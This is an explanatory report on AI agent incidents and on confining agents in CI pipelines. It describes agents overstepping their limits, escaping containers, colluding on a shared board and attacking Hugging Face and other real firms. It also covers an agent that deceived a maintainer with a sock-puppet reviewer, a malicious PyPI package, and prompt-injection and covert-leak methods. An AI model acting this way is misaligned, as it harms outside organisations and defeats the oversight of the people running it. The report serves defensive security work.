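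An impossible task was not enough by itself to make an agent use the board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If it launched 20,000, at the low end of that range, and spread the tasks evenly, about 4,400 agents had an unsolved task, but only about 1,200 used the board.

It is also hard to say how much the main model's training in persistence contributed. METR estimates that this model ran about 95% of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, ran about 5%. Without knowing how many agents OpenAI launched on each model, nobody outside the company can tell which model's agents were more likely to take part. METR also couldn't test the main model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

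### Goals taken from other agents

OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents through an official collaboration tool, and it believes they kept trying to collaborate when the tool was switched off. During training, an agent would sometimes leave a note in shared infrastructure, perhaps as a memory aid, and another agent would find it and detect that other agents were present. In the training run OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to, rose sharply.

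By July some agents were giving up their own tasks for the group. The board wanted to know what happened after an agent submitted its answer. One way to find out was for an agent to finish early and leave a script behind to report back, and other agents persuaded one with a very large budget left to do this. Another agent, under pressure to crash its own target as an experiment, reasoned, "We should obey collective."

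For the attack on Hugging Face, though, self-interest seems to have mattered more. METR had AI agents label the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several labels for each. Of these, 97 were labeled as looking for information about the grader or access to it, and 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 were labeled as following another agent's assignment, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. METR didn't have time to check the labels closely. If they are roughly right, most agents still wanted to pass their own test, and the board mainly showed them a way to do it.

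### Access that was granted or left open

OpenAI's agents had to exploit flaws to escape containment in July. In two other sets of tests that became known that summer, agents attacked real targets without having to escape.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its agents internet access so they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into two simulated networks. In 112 runs, the agents stayed within the limits of the test. In the other ten, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July.

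The worst sequence of actions came from an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. SC Media (2026) reports that it began when the agent found a real developer whose email address used a domain the agent had also seen in its test machine's network records. The agent wrongly concluded that planting code in the developer's open-source project, myNetwork, would give it control of a machine in the exercise.

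The agent created a GitHub account and opened a pull request that contained malware. A student at the University of Texas at Dallas spotted it and warned the maintainer. The agent then altered the code, denied that anything was wrong and kept pressing for a merge. It also commented from a second account, posing as an independent reviewer. AISI's technical paper, from which Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram, summarizes the agent's reasoning: it planned to wait a few minutes between the two comments so that they wouldn't look coordinated. The student later told Reuters that the replies had caused some self-doubt. Running the code in a sandbox resolved that doubt, and the maintainer closed the pull request.

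The same agent tried an ordinary prompt injection attack on the developer's own Claude Code agent by hiding instructions in an issue on another of the developer's projects.

AISI found no real-world harm from the behaviour. Its reasons for why the behaviour occurred overlap with OpenAI's. The task was hard, the agent was persistent, and in a number of runs an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But AISI says the error can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent had the instructions it needed and went out of bounds anyway. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or use their internet access against them.

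One agent also posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. Nearly all the unsanctioned actions came from Anthropic's model, so OpenAI's collaboration training is unlikely to be the only cause of this behaviour.

The model seemed to make a difference. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, both in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models accounted for none in 44 runs. These numbers call for some caution because one agent's sustained effort produced most of the actions, and some runs built on what earlier runs had left online.

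At Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers, the test machines were instead online by mistake, because of a misunderstanding with Anthropic. Anthropic had told Claude in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs for similar cases and found six runs in which Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

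In four of these runs, a fictional target company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.

The second incident is closer to the supply-chain attacks described earlier. Mythos 5 found instructions, written for a made-up company's developers, to install a Python package that didn't exist. It created a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and Mythos 5 used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

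In the third, an unreleased research model couldn't reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.

The same problem occurred with OpenAI's models at Irregular. OpenAI says Irregular notified it on 29 July. According to the statement quoted by Willison (2026), a fictional target's name again matched a real domain, and the model attacked the real website, mistaking it for part of the test.

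How an agent got online affects how much blame its conduct deserves. An agent that has to break through a barrier to get online has good reason to think it isn't meant to be there. In Irregular's test, the prompt said that the real internet was out of reach, which gave Claude a reason to think it was meant to have access to whatever it could reach.

### Whether "rogue" is the right word

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, rejects the word "rogue", which many headlines used for OpenAI's agents. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he says in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, prefers the term "genie behavior", presumably after the genie that grants a wish too literally. McKerchar (2026), in *When AI doesn’t know the target is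 real*, calls the Hugging Face breach mainly a containment problem and draws the same lessons from Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic describes its own cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the model's tendency to act as its developers intend).

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the word "rogue" fits if it means conduct far outside what OpenAI intended, without implying malicious goals. He doesn't accept that the agents simply did as they were told, because hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do the task.

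Later evidence supports Hobbhahn on this point. According to METR, the ExploitGym instructions told agents to use only one specified flaw and said any other approach would fail. The agents understood this. One noted that the user had authorised an attack on the target server but not on Hugging Face. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no agent that had decided the attack was a legitimate part of the task.

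METR looked for this awareness in only 10 to 30 transcripts, using AI agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. It is therefore hard to say how common such reasoning was, but the quotations are clear enough to show that not all the agents were confused about their limits.

A few agents held back. One refused to join the attack. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, although it kept using stolen credentials. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would be social engineering. But such reservations rarely changed what agents did. Across all the transcripts, METR found three to six agents that considered reporting the activity to a human or anyone else outside, and none that tried.

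The fault in Anthropic's cases is more mixed. Its term "operational failure" fairly describes how they began, since the agents had false information about where they were. But the term understates the fault of Opus 4.7, which identified the company as real in all four runs and never stopped because of it. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Mythos 5 recognised that publishing its package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines' clocks showed 2026. Anthropic accepts that this model went further than it should have, whatever it believed. The research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Its decision to stop is mildly encouraging because it was the newest of the three models, though Anthropic warns that three incidents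 in different scenarios are not a controlled comparison.

The reasoning of AISI's agent sometimes suggests that it knew it was dealing with the real world and sometimes that it thought it was still in the test. It is therefore unclear which it believed when it invented a second reviewer to fool a maintainer. The difference matters because deceiving a real maintainer is much worse than deceiving a character in an exercise.

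Bad containment explains how these agents reached other people's systems, but not why they tried. OpenAI's training examples show agents exceeding their limits even when there was no outside company to attack. "Rogue" is misleading if it suggests that the models had ambitions of their own. Anthropic saw no sign of that in its runs, and METR's transcripts show many agents trying to pass a test. Containment is the part of the problem that a team running agents in CI can fix itself.

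### The hundredfold reduction

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how readily a model working on ExploitGym compromises infrastructure outside its task. OpenAI compared its short, generic research prompts with the harness and system prompt from its products. In preliminary experiments, the product setup could cut the behaviour to less than 1% of its level under the research prompts.

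If this holds up, the behaviour depends heavily on the instructions and software around the model. OpenAI says the system prompts in Codex encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. AISI and Anthropic think clearer limits in their prompts might have helped, though neither has reported testing this. But ExploitGym's instructions already limited the agents to one flaw, and the agents looked for ways around that limit.

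OpenAI gives no absolute rates for this result, and it says the behaviour "can" fall this far, which may describe the best case. It changed the harness and the prompt together, so the result doesn't show which of them helped. Its report calls the harness ChatGPT's in one place and Codex's in another. The experiment covers only one hacking benchmark, and a CI agent that can't get a build to work may respond differently. A team that runs a model in its own harness, with its own short prompt, may be closer to OpenAI's research setup than to OpenAI's products.

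Even if the hundredfold reduction is real, it might not be enough at the scale OpenAI was working at. Suppose one in ten agents would attack outside infrastructure under the research prompt. The production setup would reduce that to one in a thousand, but about 20 agents in a batch of 20,000 would still try. In July, one agent found the first way into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others followed.

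## How well do network limits and sandboxes confine an agent?

If a few agents will attack outside systems even when well instructed, something other than the model has to stop them. Sandboxes and network limits can do this because they apply to every agent, whatever it has decided to do. But each control blocks only certain actions, and some controls fail at the same time.

### What each layer stops

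Many CI services run each job on a temporary runner and delete it when the job ends, so the next job doesn't inherit altered files or hidden programs. A temporary runner doesn't limit what an agent does during the job, though, and deleting it doesn't remove what the agent has written elsewhere. OpenAI gave every run its own container, yet the agents' messages remained in the package store.

A container separates programs that run on the same machine. Each container has its own view of the files, processes and network, but they all share the machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, which enforces the separation. A flaw in the kernel can let an agent escape its container, as happened at OpenAI on 19 July. OpenAI says that flaw was recent but already public, so faster patching might have prevented the escape.

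A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. To escape, an agent that takes control of this kernel must still break the software that simulates the hardware, which usually offers much less to attack than a full operating system. OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, a guide for developers, recommends isolated computing such as virtual machines for code that agents write, with separate environments for workloads that must not share data. GitHub's hosted runners are virtual machines, so CI jobs on them already have this protection.

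Unlike these layers, an egress allowlist specifies which outside systems the agent can contact, but its value depends on what enforces it.

A filtering proxy can enforce network limits by receiving the agent's web requests and passing on only those for permitted destinations. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy can usually identify the site but not the page. GitHub's *Network Permissions*, which documents the firewall for Agentic Workflows, describes an option to decrypt the traffic so the firewall can allow some addresses on a site and block others. Without this option, a team that wants its agent to read one repository on GitHub has to allow the whole site.

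An agent may be able to switch off or avoid a filter that runs on its own machine, so a firewall is best placed outside that machine. In its March roadmap, GitHub (2026) planned a firewall outside the runner's virtual machine that would keep working even if an attacker gained root access inside. GitHub aimed for a public preview within six to nine months. By late July, the firewall was in technical preview and only logged traffic, and GitHub described blocking as future work.

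Some organisations can also get an outside firewall by placing GitHub's hosted runners inside their own private network on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where their existing firewall rules apply to the runners automatically (GitHub, 2024). However, this can increase an agent's reach, because an agent on such a runner also gets the access to internal databases and package stores that GitHub presents as a benefit of the feature. For runners that companies host themselves, Microsoft's *Designing GitHub Actions Runners on Private AKS* similarly states that access to private systems makes the runner part of the security boundary.

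### Layers that fail together

A second layer of confinement adds almost nothing if it shares its weak point with the first. Suppose an agent has to get through two layers, each with a 5% chance of failing. If the failures are unrelated, both layers fail 0.25% of the time. If both layers depend on the same thing and fail only when it does, they fail together 5% of the time, which is 20 times as often.

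GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* describes a firewall that runs the agent, a filtering proxy and a second proxy in three Docker containers. According to GitHub's overview of the framework, the second proxy keeps authentication tokens away from the agent. Docker containers on one machine normally share its kernel, so an agent that escaped through a kernel flaw might be able to control the filter and take the tokens. The design is still reasonable for a temporary runner, because the agent would first need a working kernel exploit. GitHub is also planning a firewall outside the virtual machine, which should survive such an escape.

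A shared credential also weakens the separation between agents. OpenAI's containers isolated the agents from one another, but many of them used the same login for the package store, so that login couldn't separate their activity there.

A shared administrator account is easier to overlook because it doesn't appear on a network diagram. If one cloud account can both start workloads and edit the firewall, anyone who takes over the account can remove the firewall. After OpenAI's agents obtained cloud credentials on 19 July, they changed the network boundary that was supposed to contain them by creating load balancers, which pass traffic from the internet to internal machines.

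### Tracing transitive reach

A team can work out an agent's transitive reach by drawing a graph. Each system is a point, and an arrow runs from one system to another if someone who controls the first could contact the second or change what it runs.

An agent's transitive reach is the set of systems it could contact, either directly or through other systems it has taken over. In symbols, if R₀ contains only the agent, and Rₖ₊₁ is Rₖ plus every system that a member of Rₖ can contact, the transitive reach is the set at which R stops growing. This is a worst case, since the agent would need a usable flaw or credential for every takeover.

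A hypothetical CI agent has an allowlist with three entries: an internal package proxy, the API for its language model and a public code host. A release job elsewhere in the company installs packages from the same proxy. At first the proxy can contact any address on the internet. The team then limits it to the npm and PyPI registries.

| Service on the agent's allowlist | What a takeover adds before the change | What a takeover adds after the change |
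|---|---|---|
| Package proxy | The whole internet, and the release job | npm, PyPI and the release job |
| Model API | The provider's systems | The provider's systems |
| Code host | The host's systems, and jobs that use code from it | The host's systems, and jobs that use code from it |

A single firewall rule makes a large improvement. Before the change, the agent can reach every site on the internet in two steps. Afterwards, it can reach only two sites through the proxy.

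Even if the proxy's own connections are limited, the agent can still affect the release job, because the job runs whatever the proxy supplies. To prevent this, the team could give release jobs a separate proxy or check each package against a fingerprint recorded where the agent can't change it.

The agent can also send information out without a takeover, either through the model API, which has to receive its text, or through public posts on the code host.

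Every extra service an agent is allowed to reach may give it a way out. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent can reach three services, and each independently has a 5% chance of containing a flaw it could exploit. The chance that at least one offers a way out is then 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. With ten services, it would be 40.1%.

The services' failures are probably not independent, since services run by one company often share a software library, a login system or an administrator. If the three services in the example always failed together, the chance of a way out would fall to 5%, but the agent would get all three at once. However the failures are related, the chance of a way out can't exceed 15%.

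The 5% is the bigger uncertainty, because it depends on how hard someone looks for flaws. A more capable model, or a thousand agents sharing their findings, raises it for every service at once. OpenAI's agents exploited at least three previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a widely used commercial product, between 26 June and 13 July.

### Hardening a package proxy

GitLab made four recommendations for package proxies in August, and OpenAI's experience is a useful test of them.

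GitLab advises blocking every route into the proxy that a build client never uses. A client only downloads files, so it doesn't need the proxy's administration, configuration or token-renewal functions. OpenAI did part of this when it rebuilt Artifactory in early July. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt Artifactory failed on 6 July, but another succeeded about 35 hours later.

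GitLab's rule is stricter because it is based on what a client needs rather than on the flaws defenders have found. It should have stopped agents from creating the directories where they left messages. But it might not have stopped the takeover of 13 July, which exploited the way Artifactory processes Ruby packages, because a build that uses Ruby may well need that function. A team can at least turn off the package formats that none of its projects use.

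GitLab says the proxy should make outbound connections only to the registries it serves. This is probably the most valuable of the four measures, because it limits the damage even after an agent has taken over the proxy. But a firewall outside the proxy has to enforce the restriction. OpenAI's agents became Artifactory administrators in June, so they could have undone a restriction set only in Artifactory.

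GitLab also recommends monitoring the proxy. Normal proxy traffic is repetitive enough that long connections, large outbound transfers and requests for missing packages stand out.

The last recommendation is to treat any internal service that an untrusted workload can reach as if it were exposed to the internet. Administrators often patch internal services slowly and give them weak logins because only colleagues can connect. That reasoning fails when an agent can also connect, because the agent may run a stranger's code or may itself attack the service.

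Even a hardened proxy will fetch a malicious package if a registry on its list hosts one. OpenAI's agents stored harmful packages and images at an outside artifact service so that a proxy would fetch them. In October, GitHub (2026) released a preview of a package firewall that checks packages before they reach a runner or coding agent. Administrators can have it block packages with known malware or vulnerabilities and hold back new releases for a set period. The firewall covers only npm packages, is available only to GitHub Enterprise Cloud customers, and works only on machines configured to use it. An agent that can change that configuration and still reach the public registry can bypass the check.

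### OpenAI's new design

On 20 July, in its first response to the July incident, OpenAI required every workload in the affected research environment to run in a small virtual machine and initially blocked all outbound traffic from those workloads. It also cut the private links to its web-reading service, WebCache.

The permanent design assumes that any single workload, service or machine may be compromised. High-risk and untrusted code must run in virtual-machine sandboxes, with separate layers of network isolation at the sandbox and in the wider cluster. OpenAI says technical controls deny this code both direct and transitive internet access. Other controls are meant to stop workloads or compromised services from changing their own network limits.

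The virtual machines address the container escape of 19 July. The two new network layers are also sensible, but they would not have prevented the main escape by themselves. In July, the agents got around the old network controls through the exception for Artifactory. If both new layers allow traffic to the same weak service, an agent can get through both the same way.

OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach, so that none of them offers a less protected route. This is the most important part of the redesign, but OpenAI describes it in the least detail.

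High-risk workloads may still use one shared service, a cached internet service, when a specific workflow needs it. OpenAI can also permit other research workloads to fetch live pages through this service, so it must have some connection to the internet. Unless OpenAI runs separate copies, an agent in a high-risk workload that took over the service could reach the internet through it. Agents had already misused WebCache in May. OpenAI plans to have its own models attack the new environment regularly, which is a good way to look for such gaps.

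The July evidence supports blocking all outbound connections by default, because OpenAI's firewall did stop direct connections. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, included this measure in its advice after the incident. However, the group's Gadi Evron told ITWeb that companies must put controls within agents and watch their decisions "rather than relying on external telemetry or sandboxing".

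### Default settings in Codex, Copilot and Claude Code

Teams outside the AI laboratories mostly rely on the limits that vendors supply. These vary a lot, even between products from the same company.

| Product | Internet access by default | Main exemptions | What applies in CI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud | Off while the agent works | Setup scripts have full access | Runs in OpenAI's containers, not on the team's runner |
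| Codex command-line program | Off for commands the agent runs | Web search, through a cached index | OpenAI lists a read-only setting for CI |
| Copilot cloud agent | Firewall on, with package registries allowed | Setup steps and separate tool servers | The firewall works only inside the GitHub Actions environment |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Firewall on, with a short list of basic sites | Sites the chosen agent needs to operate | The same firewall, including when Claude is the agent |
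| Claude Code Action in an ordinary workflow | GitHub's hosted runner imposes no limit | Not applicable | The team must restrict the agent or the runner's network |

According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, Codex cloud runs setup scripts with full internet access, then starts the agent with access off unless the user has enabled it. OpenAI also removes the environment's secrets before the agent starts. These measures protect against an agent that misbehaves or follows a planted instruction, but not against a malicious package whose installation script runs during setup, when both the secrets and the internet are available.

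The command-line version relies on sandboxing features of the user's operating system. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says commands have no network access by default and can write only within the project's folder and temporary directories. In OpenAI's setting for CI, the agent can only read files and never asks for approval, which suits reviewing code but not repairing it.

Turning on network access for Codex commands gives them unrestricted access unless the team also enables a separate filtering feature. That feature allows only the outside destinations the user lists. It also blocks private addresses by default, which is useful in a build system because internal package stores usually have private addresses.

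When Codex runs in a Docker container, Docker may block the Linux functions that Codex's sandbox needs. In that case, OpenAI suggests turning off the sandbox and using the container as the boundary. A malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials. OpenAI therefore says to use its ready-made containers this way only with trusted repositories, which would exclude a public project that accepts pull requests from strangers.

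OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a network policy for its own staff that is stricter than the basic on-or-off setting requires. The policy allows expected destinations and blocks unwanted ones, and Codex needs approval to reach an unfamiliar domain. In an unattended CI job, nobody is available to approve the connection, so the job would have to refuse it.

Copilot's cloud agent has a firewall on by default, but the recommended allowlist is broad. It includes the package registries of about a dozen programming languages, common container registries and the package sources of several operating systems. The firewall covers only programs that the agent starts through its shell tool. It doesn't cover setup steps or Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are separate programs that supply an agent with extra tools. GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may get past the firewall and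 that customers shouldn't consider it a comprehensive solution. Guan's bypass in the spring supports this warning.

Since April, organisation administrators have been able to enforce the firewall across all their repositories and stop individual projects from adding sites, according to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026). By default, though, these settings are still controlled separately for each repository. GitHub has been testing a sandbox for Copilot sessions on a developer's own computer, but IlSoftware.it's *GitHub Copilot aggiunge una sandbox locale* reports that it doesn't cover cloud or remote sessions.

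Agentic Workflows start from a shorter list of allowed sites, mainly those for security certificates, Ubuntu, Microsoft software and common package mirrors. Maintainers can add whole groups, such as everything needed for Python packages, or deny all access. Allowing a domain also allows its subdomains, which is convenient but risky if the site lets strangers create them.

The same firewall covers Copilot, Claude, Codex and Gemini when they run inside Agentic Workflows, but not Claude Code Action when it runs in an ordinary workflow. Claude Code Action is by far the most common of the three vendors' components in CI, so many projects depend on whatever restrictions they have set up themselves.

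### What tighter limits cost

Builds need packages, so almost every useful allowlist includes a registry or a proxy for one. Registries also accept uploads. During a test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. Allowing only downloads would help, and GitHub plans to let its new firewall restrict web requests by type. But a download request can also carry information out, for example in the name of the requested file.

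Codex cloud avoids part of this problem by installing packages in a separate phase before the agent starts. The agent then can't add a library halfway through a task, so if a dependency is missing, someone has to change the setup and run the job again. This restriction seems acceptable for a job that reviews code or fixes small bugs, but it is a bigger drawback for an agent that has to upgrade a project's dependencies.

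Browsing is harder to limit because some tasks need live pages from sites that nobody can predict. By default, Codex searches an index of web pages that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. This makes it harder for an attacker to get new instructions to the agent, but OpenAI still advises treating the results as untrusted. The index can also be out of date, so it may not help an agent find out why a library version released that morning broke the build.

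An allowed site can also relay traffic between an agent and places that are not on the list. In July, OpenAI's agents used a public screenshot service to request information from other sites and return the answers as an image. They also controlled the machines they had taken over at Hugging Face by exchanging commands and results through a public dataset on Hugging Face. A filter that checked only the site's name would have detected a connection to a popular AI platform. Novee's attack on Claude Code exploited the same weakness by sending stolen data to a Hugging Face repository.

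Filtering by exact address narrows such channels but requires the firewall to decrypt the traffic, and GitHub recommends it only where a team needs it. As a simpler precaution, GitHub's Agentic Workflows remove links to sites outside the allowlist from the content they process, because a link's address can contain stolen data.

Strict limits can encourage the behaviour they are meant to contain. OpenAI found that, during training, its models were especially likely to probe their surroundings when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. A CI agent may face the same problem if its allowlist omits a package server it needs. Copilot's firewall handles this fairly well by adding a warning to the pull request when it blocks a request. The warning lists the address and the command responsible, so a maintainer can decide whether to add the site to the allowlist.

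## Which credentials and permissions should an agent's job hold?

A job whose agent reads text from strangers should hold a token that has read-only access to one repository and expires when the job ends. The agent should have access to no other secrets, and a separate job running an ordinary script should make any changes the agent proposes. Network limits can't replace these restrictions, because an agent could post a stolen token in a review comment on a site it is allowed to contact.

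Many projects give their agents broader permissions. Microsoft (2026) describes agents that review pull requests and, in more advanced configurations, also modify files, create commits and open further pull requests from the same runner. Anyone who can steer such an agent can use those permissions too.

### What each measure removes

A read-only token stops the agent from changing the repository. If an attacker steers the agent or steals the token, the attacker still can't push code, move a release tag or edit an issue. Read access does little harm when the token covers only one public repository, but it can do a lot of harm if the token also covers private ones.

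Setting `persist-credentials: false` stops the standard checkout action from leaving the job's token on the runner's disk. It does not affect other credentials, such as the API key for the model.

Restricting the agent's tools, especially its shell, takes away the means used in most credential thefts. But even a short list of tools can be unsafe. In Aikido's attack on Google's triage agent, a tool for editing issues was enough to publish the credentials.

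If an agent loads instruction files only from the trusted branch, a stranger can no longer use those files to instruct the agent that reviews their work. Anthropic adopted part of this measure after a researcher reported a related flaw. According to OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, Claude Code Action read a list of tool servers from the pull request's branch and started all of them. A stranger could therefore run code on the runner without having to manipulate the model. OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* (2026) reports that version 1.0.74 restores that list and the `.claude` folder from the branch the pull request targets before the agent starts. OSV does not list CLAUDE.md, the file used in GitInject's attacks, among the restored items, so a team should check how its version treats that file.

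In July, GitHub (2026) changed Copilot code review to read its instructions from the pull request's branch instead of the target branch, so that teams can test new instructions before merging them. It also added CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md to the files the reviewer reads. This is convenient when only colleagues open pull requests, but the announcement lists no exception for forks, so outsiders may also be able to change the reviewer's instructions.

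Limiting who can trigger the agent prevents a stranger's text from starting it. Few actions have such a setting, but GitHub now offers one outside the workflow file. GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* describes a feature, introduced as a public preview, that lets administrators list which people, roles and apps may start workflows, and which events may do so. These rules still apply if a maintainer copies a careless example into a workflow. They also let a project accept code from someone without letting that person run CI.

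Human approval can come before the run or before a write. GitHub can hold a workflow run on an outsider's contribution until a maintainer approves the run, and eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk* recommends requiring this approval before such a run gets any secrets. Isbarov and colleagues note that refusing the run stops every attack they studied, because the agent never starts, but approving it leaves the agent just as exposed. Before approving, the maintainer therefore has to check for instructions aimed at the agent, including ones that GitHub's page doesn't display.

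A person who reviews a write before it happens can judge the actual change instead of guessing what the agent will do. By default, when somebody mentions Claude in a comment, Claude Code Action commits its changes to a new branch and posts a link, and a person must click the link to open the pull request. Anthropic's guide to the action, *Security*, presents this as a way to keep a human in control. The agent still needs permission to create the branch.

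### Nine attacks and five ordinary tasks

Isbarov and colleagues tested several of these measures against the nine GitInject attacks that arrive by pull request. Four steal a credential, four manipulate a review and one wastes money. To measure how each defence affected ordinary work, they also gave the agents five routine tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or noticing that the documentation no longer matched the code. They ran every attack and task five times under each defence.

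| Defence | Attacks that still worked | Ordinary tasks completed | What got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 | Everything |
| No token left on disk | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 | Four manipulated reviews, theft of the Gemini key, wasted money |
| Restricted tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Four manipulated reviews, wasted money |
| Markdown files removed from the checkout | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 | One theft and one manipulated review through the pull-request description, wasted money |
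| Agent may advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Everything |
| Only trusted authors can trigger the agent | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Nothing |
| Recommended combination: no token on disk, restricted tools, no Markdown files | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 | One manipulated review, wasted money |
| Recommended combination plus the author filter | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 | Nothing |

Keeping the token off the disk is the only measure that caused no tasks to fail, and Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every repository that uses the checkout action, with or without an agent. Restricting tools and removing Markdown files each caused one task to fail. Combining them also caused only one failure, so the same task probably fails under each measure.

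The table is not enough reason to use the author filter alone, even though the filter does better there than the full combination. All nine attacks come from people outside the trusted list, so the filter was bound to block them. It would do nothing about a malicious instruction file that somebody had already merged. It also denies outside contributors the automatic review that the project set up the agent to provide.

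The recommended combination still lets an attacker manipulate a review through the pull-request description. In GitInject's main tests, that attack worked only on GPT-4o mini and two of Google's Flash models, so a project with a stronger model may do better than the table suggests.

Removing Markdown files is a crude defence, because it hides real documentation from the reviewer and misses instructions in other formats.

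### Why manipulated reviews and wasted money survive

Most of these measures remove a credential or a tool, but an attacker can manipulate a review without either. Restricting the agent's actions can't detect a sentence that the agent didn't write. The measures that helped removed the planted instruction or blocked its author.

Forbidding the agent to merge blocked none of the nine attacks, but it is still worth doing. Isbarov and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the review missed the flaw, regardless of what happened afterwards. A reviewer that can't merge leaves the decision to a person, who may catch what the agent missed. That person has to read the code rather than rely on the agent's clean report, which the attacker controls.

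Restricting an agent's tools doesn't stop an attacker from wasting the team's money, because the provider charges for text as soon as the model reads it. A workflow can't lower GitHub's limit on the length of a pull-request description, but it can count the characters and reject a long description before calling the model. This would also turn away some honest contributors who have a lot to explain. GitHub's Agentic Workflows also let a team set a budget for each run, which limits the cost of one attack but not the number of attacks.

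### A reviewer split into two jobs

Suppose the maintainers of a public software library want an agent to review strangers' pull requests automatically. If a single job runs the agent and posts its comments, that job needs write access while reading text that may be hostile. The maintainers can instead run the agent in one job and post its comments from another.

To get the model's API key, the workflow has to use the privileged `pull_request_target` trigger, which the library's administrators must now allow explicitly.

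The reading job runs the agent with a token that can read this repository and nothing else. A proxy outside the agent's container holds the model's API key and adds it to the agent's requests. The job checks out the library's own main branch so that the harness loads the maintainers' instruction files. The agent receives the proposed changes as text. Anthropic's guide shows a different setup that copies the stranger's files into a subfolder, but version 7 of GitHub's checkout action blocks fetching a fork's code that way.

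The agent has no shell and can't post anything. It can only return a list of up to ten findings in JSON, each with a file, a line number, one of 20 categories and a short comment.

The posting job runs a script with no language model. Its token can comment on pull requests but can't change code. The script:

- takes the pull request's number from GitHub's record of the event, so the agent can't redirect the comments to another pull request;
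- rejects any output that doesn't fit the format, or that names a file or line outside the pull request;
- removes links, and handles the comments as data without ever pasting them into a shell command;
- posts a review that comments and never approves.

Without these checks, the posting job would use whatever the agent returned, as the second job did in the OpenAI issue labeller that Wang and colleagues analysed.

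If a stranger uses a pull request to take complete control of the agent, they still can't use it to push code, approve the pull request or steal a publishing credential. But they can make the agent hide the flaw they planted, invent flaws in good code, or post misleading advice under the project's name. If another agent in the project trusts comments from the project's own automation, the stranger could also use a comment to pass instructions to that agent.

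The agent can also leak anything it can read, since the comments are public. Removing the free text wouldn't prevent this. In a 500-line pull request, each finding can point to any line and use any of 20 categories, which makes 10,000 combinations, or about 13.3 bits. Ten findings in a chosen order can carry about 133 bits, enough for a 128-bit secret key, and all ten would pass the script's checks. The library therefore has to keep secrets away from the agent.

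Noma Security demonstrated such a leak in July 2026 with an attack it called GitLost. It hid instructions in a public issue, and an agent in GitHub's Agentic Workflows published confidential data in a public comment, according to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that the data came from private repositories and that a single issue was enough. The agent needed only read access to private repositories and permission to comment in a public one, not permission to write code.

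### GitHub's Agentic Workflows

GitHub's framework divides the work in much the same way and adds checks before and after the agent runs. Beforehand, it cleans the text of the event that triggered the run. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, this step turns hidden HTML comments into visible text, but it can't remove an instruction written in plain English.

A second filter selects text by its author. In public repositories, the agent by default receives only content from owners, members and collaborators. Workflows that start on a pull request also ignore forks unless a maintainer allows them, according to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*. Like GitInject's author filter, these defaults prevent the agent from triaging strangers' issues, because it can't read them. Maintainers can accept content from more authors, or a trusted reviewer can release individual items to the agent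 with a label. The label seems better for a small project, though it brings back some of the work the agent was supposed to save.

GitHub aimed to give the agent no secrets, according to its *Under the hood* (2026). Separate containers hold the credentials for the model and for outside tools. The agent still needs the runner's compilers and other programs, so GitHub gives it read-only access to the runner's files and covers selected folders with empty ones. GitHub cautions that the model proxy doesn't check which program in the agent's container is calling it, so malicious code there could run up a bill without obtaining the key.

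When the agent finishes, a second agent checks the proposed changes for leaked secrets and malicious code. By default it runs on the same AI engine as the first, and it reads text the first agent produced under the attacker's influence, so one well-made instruction might fool both. Teams can add conventional scanners, which don't have this weakness.

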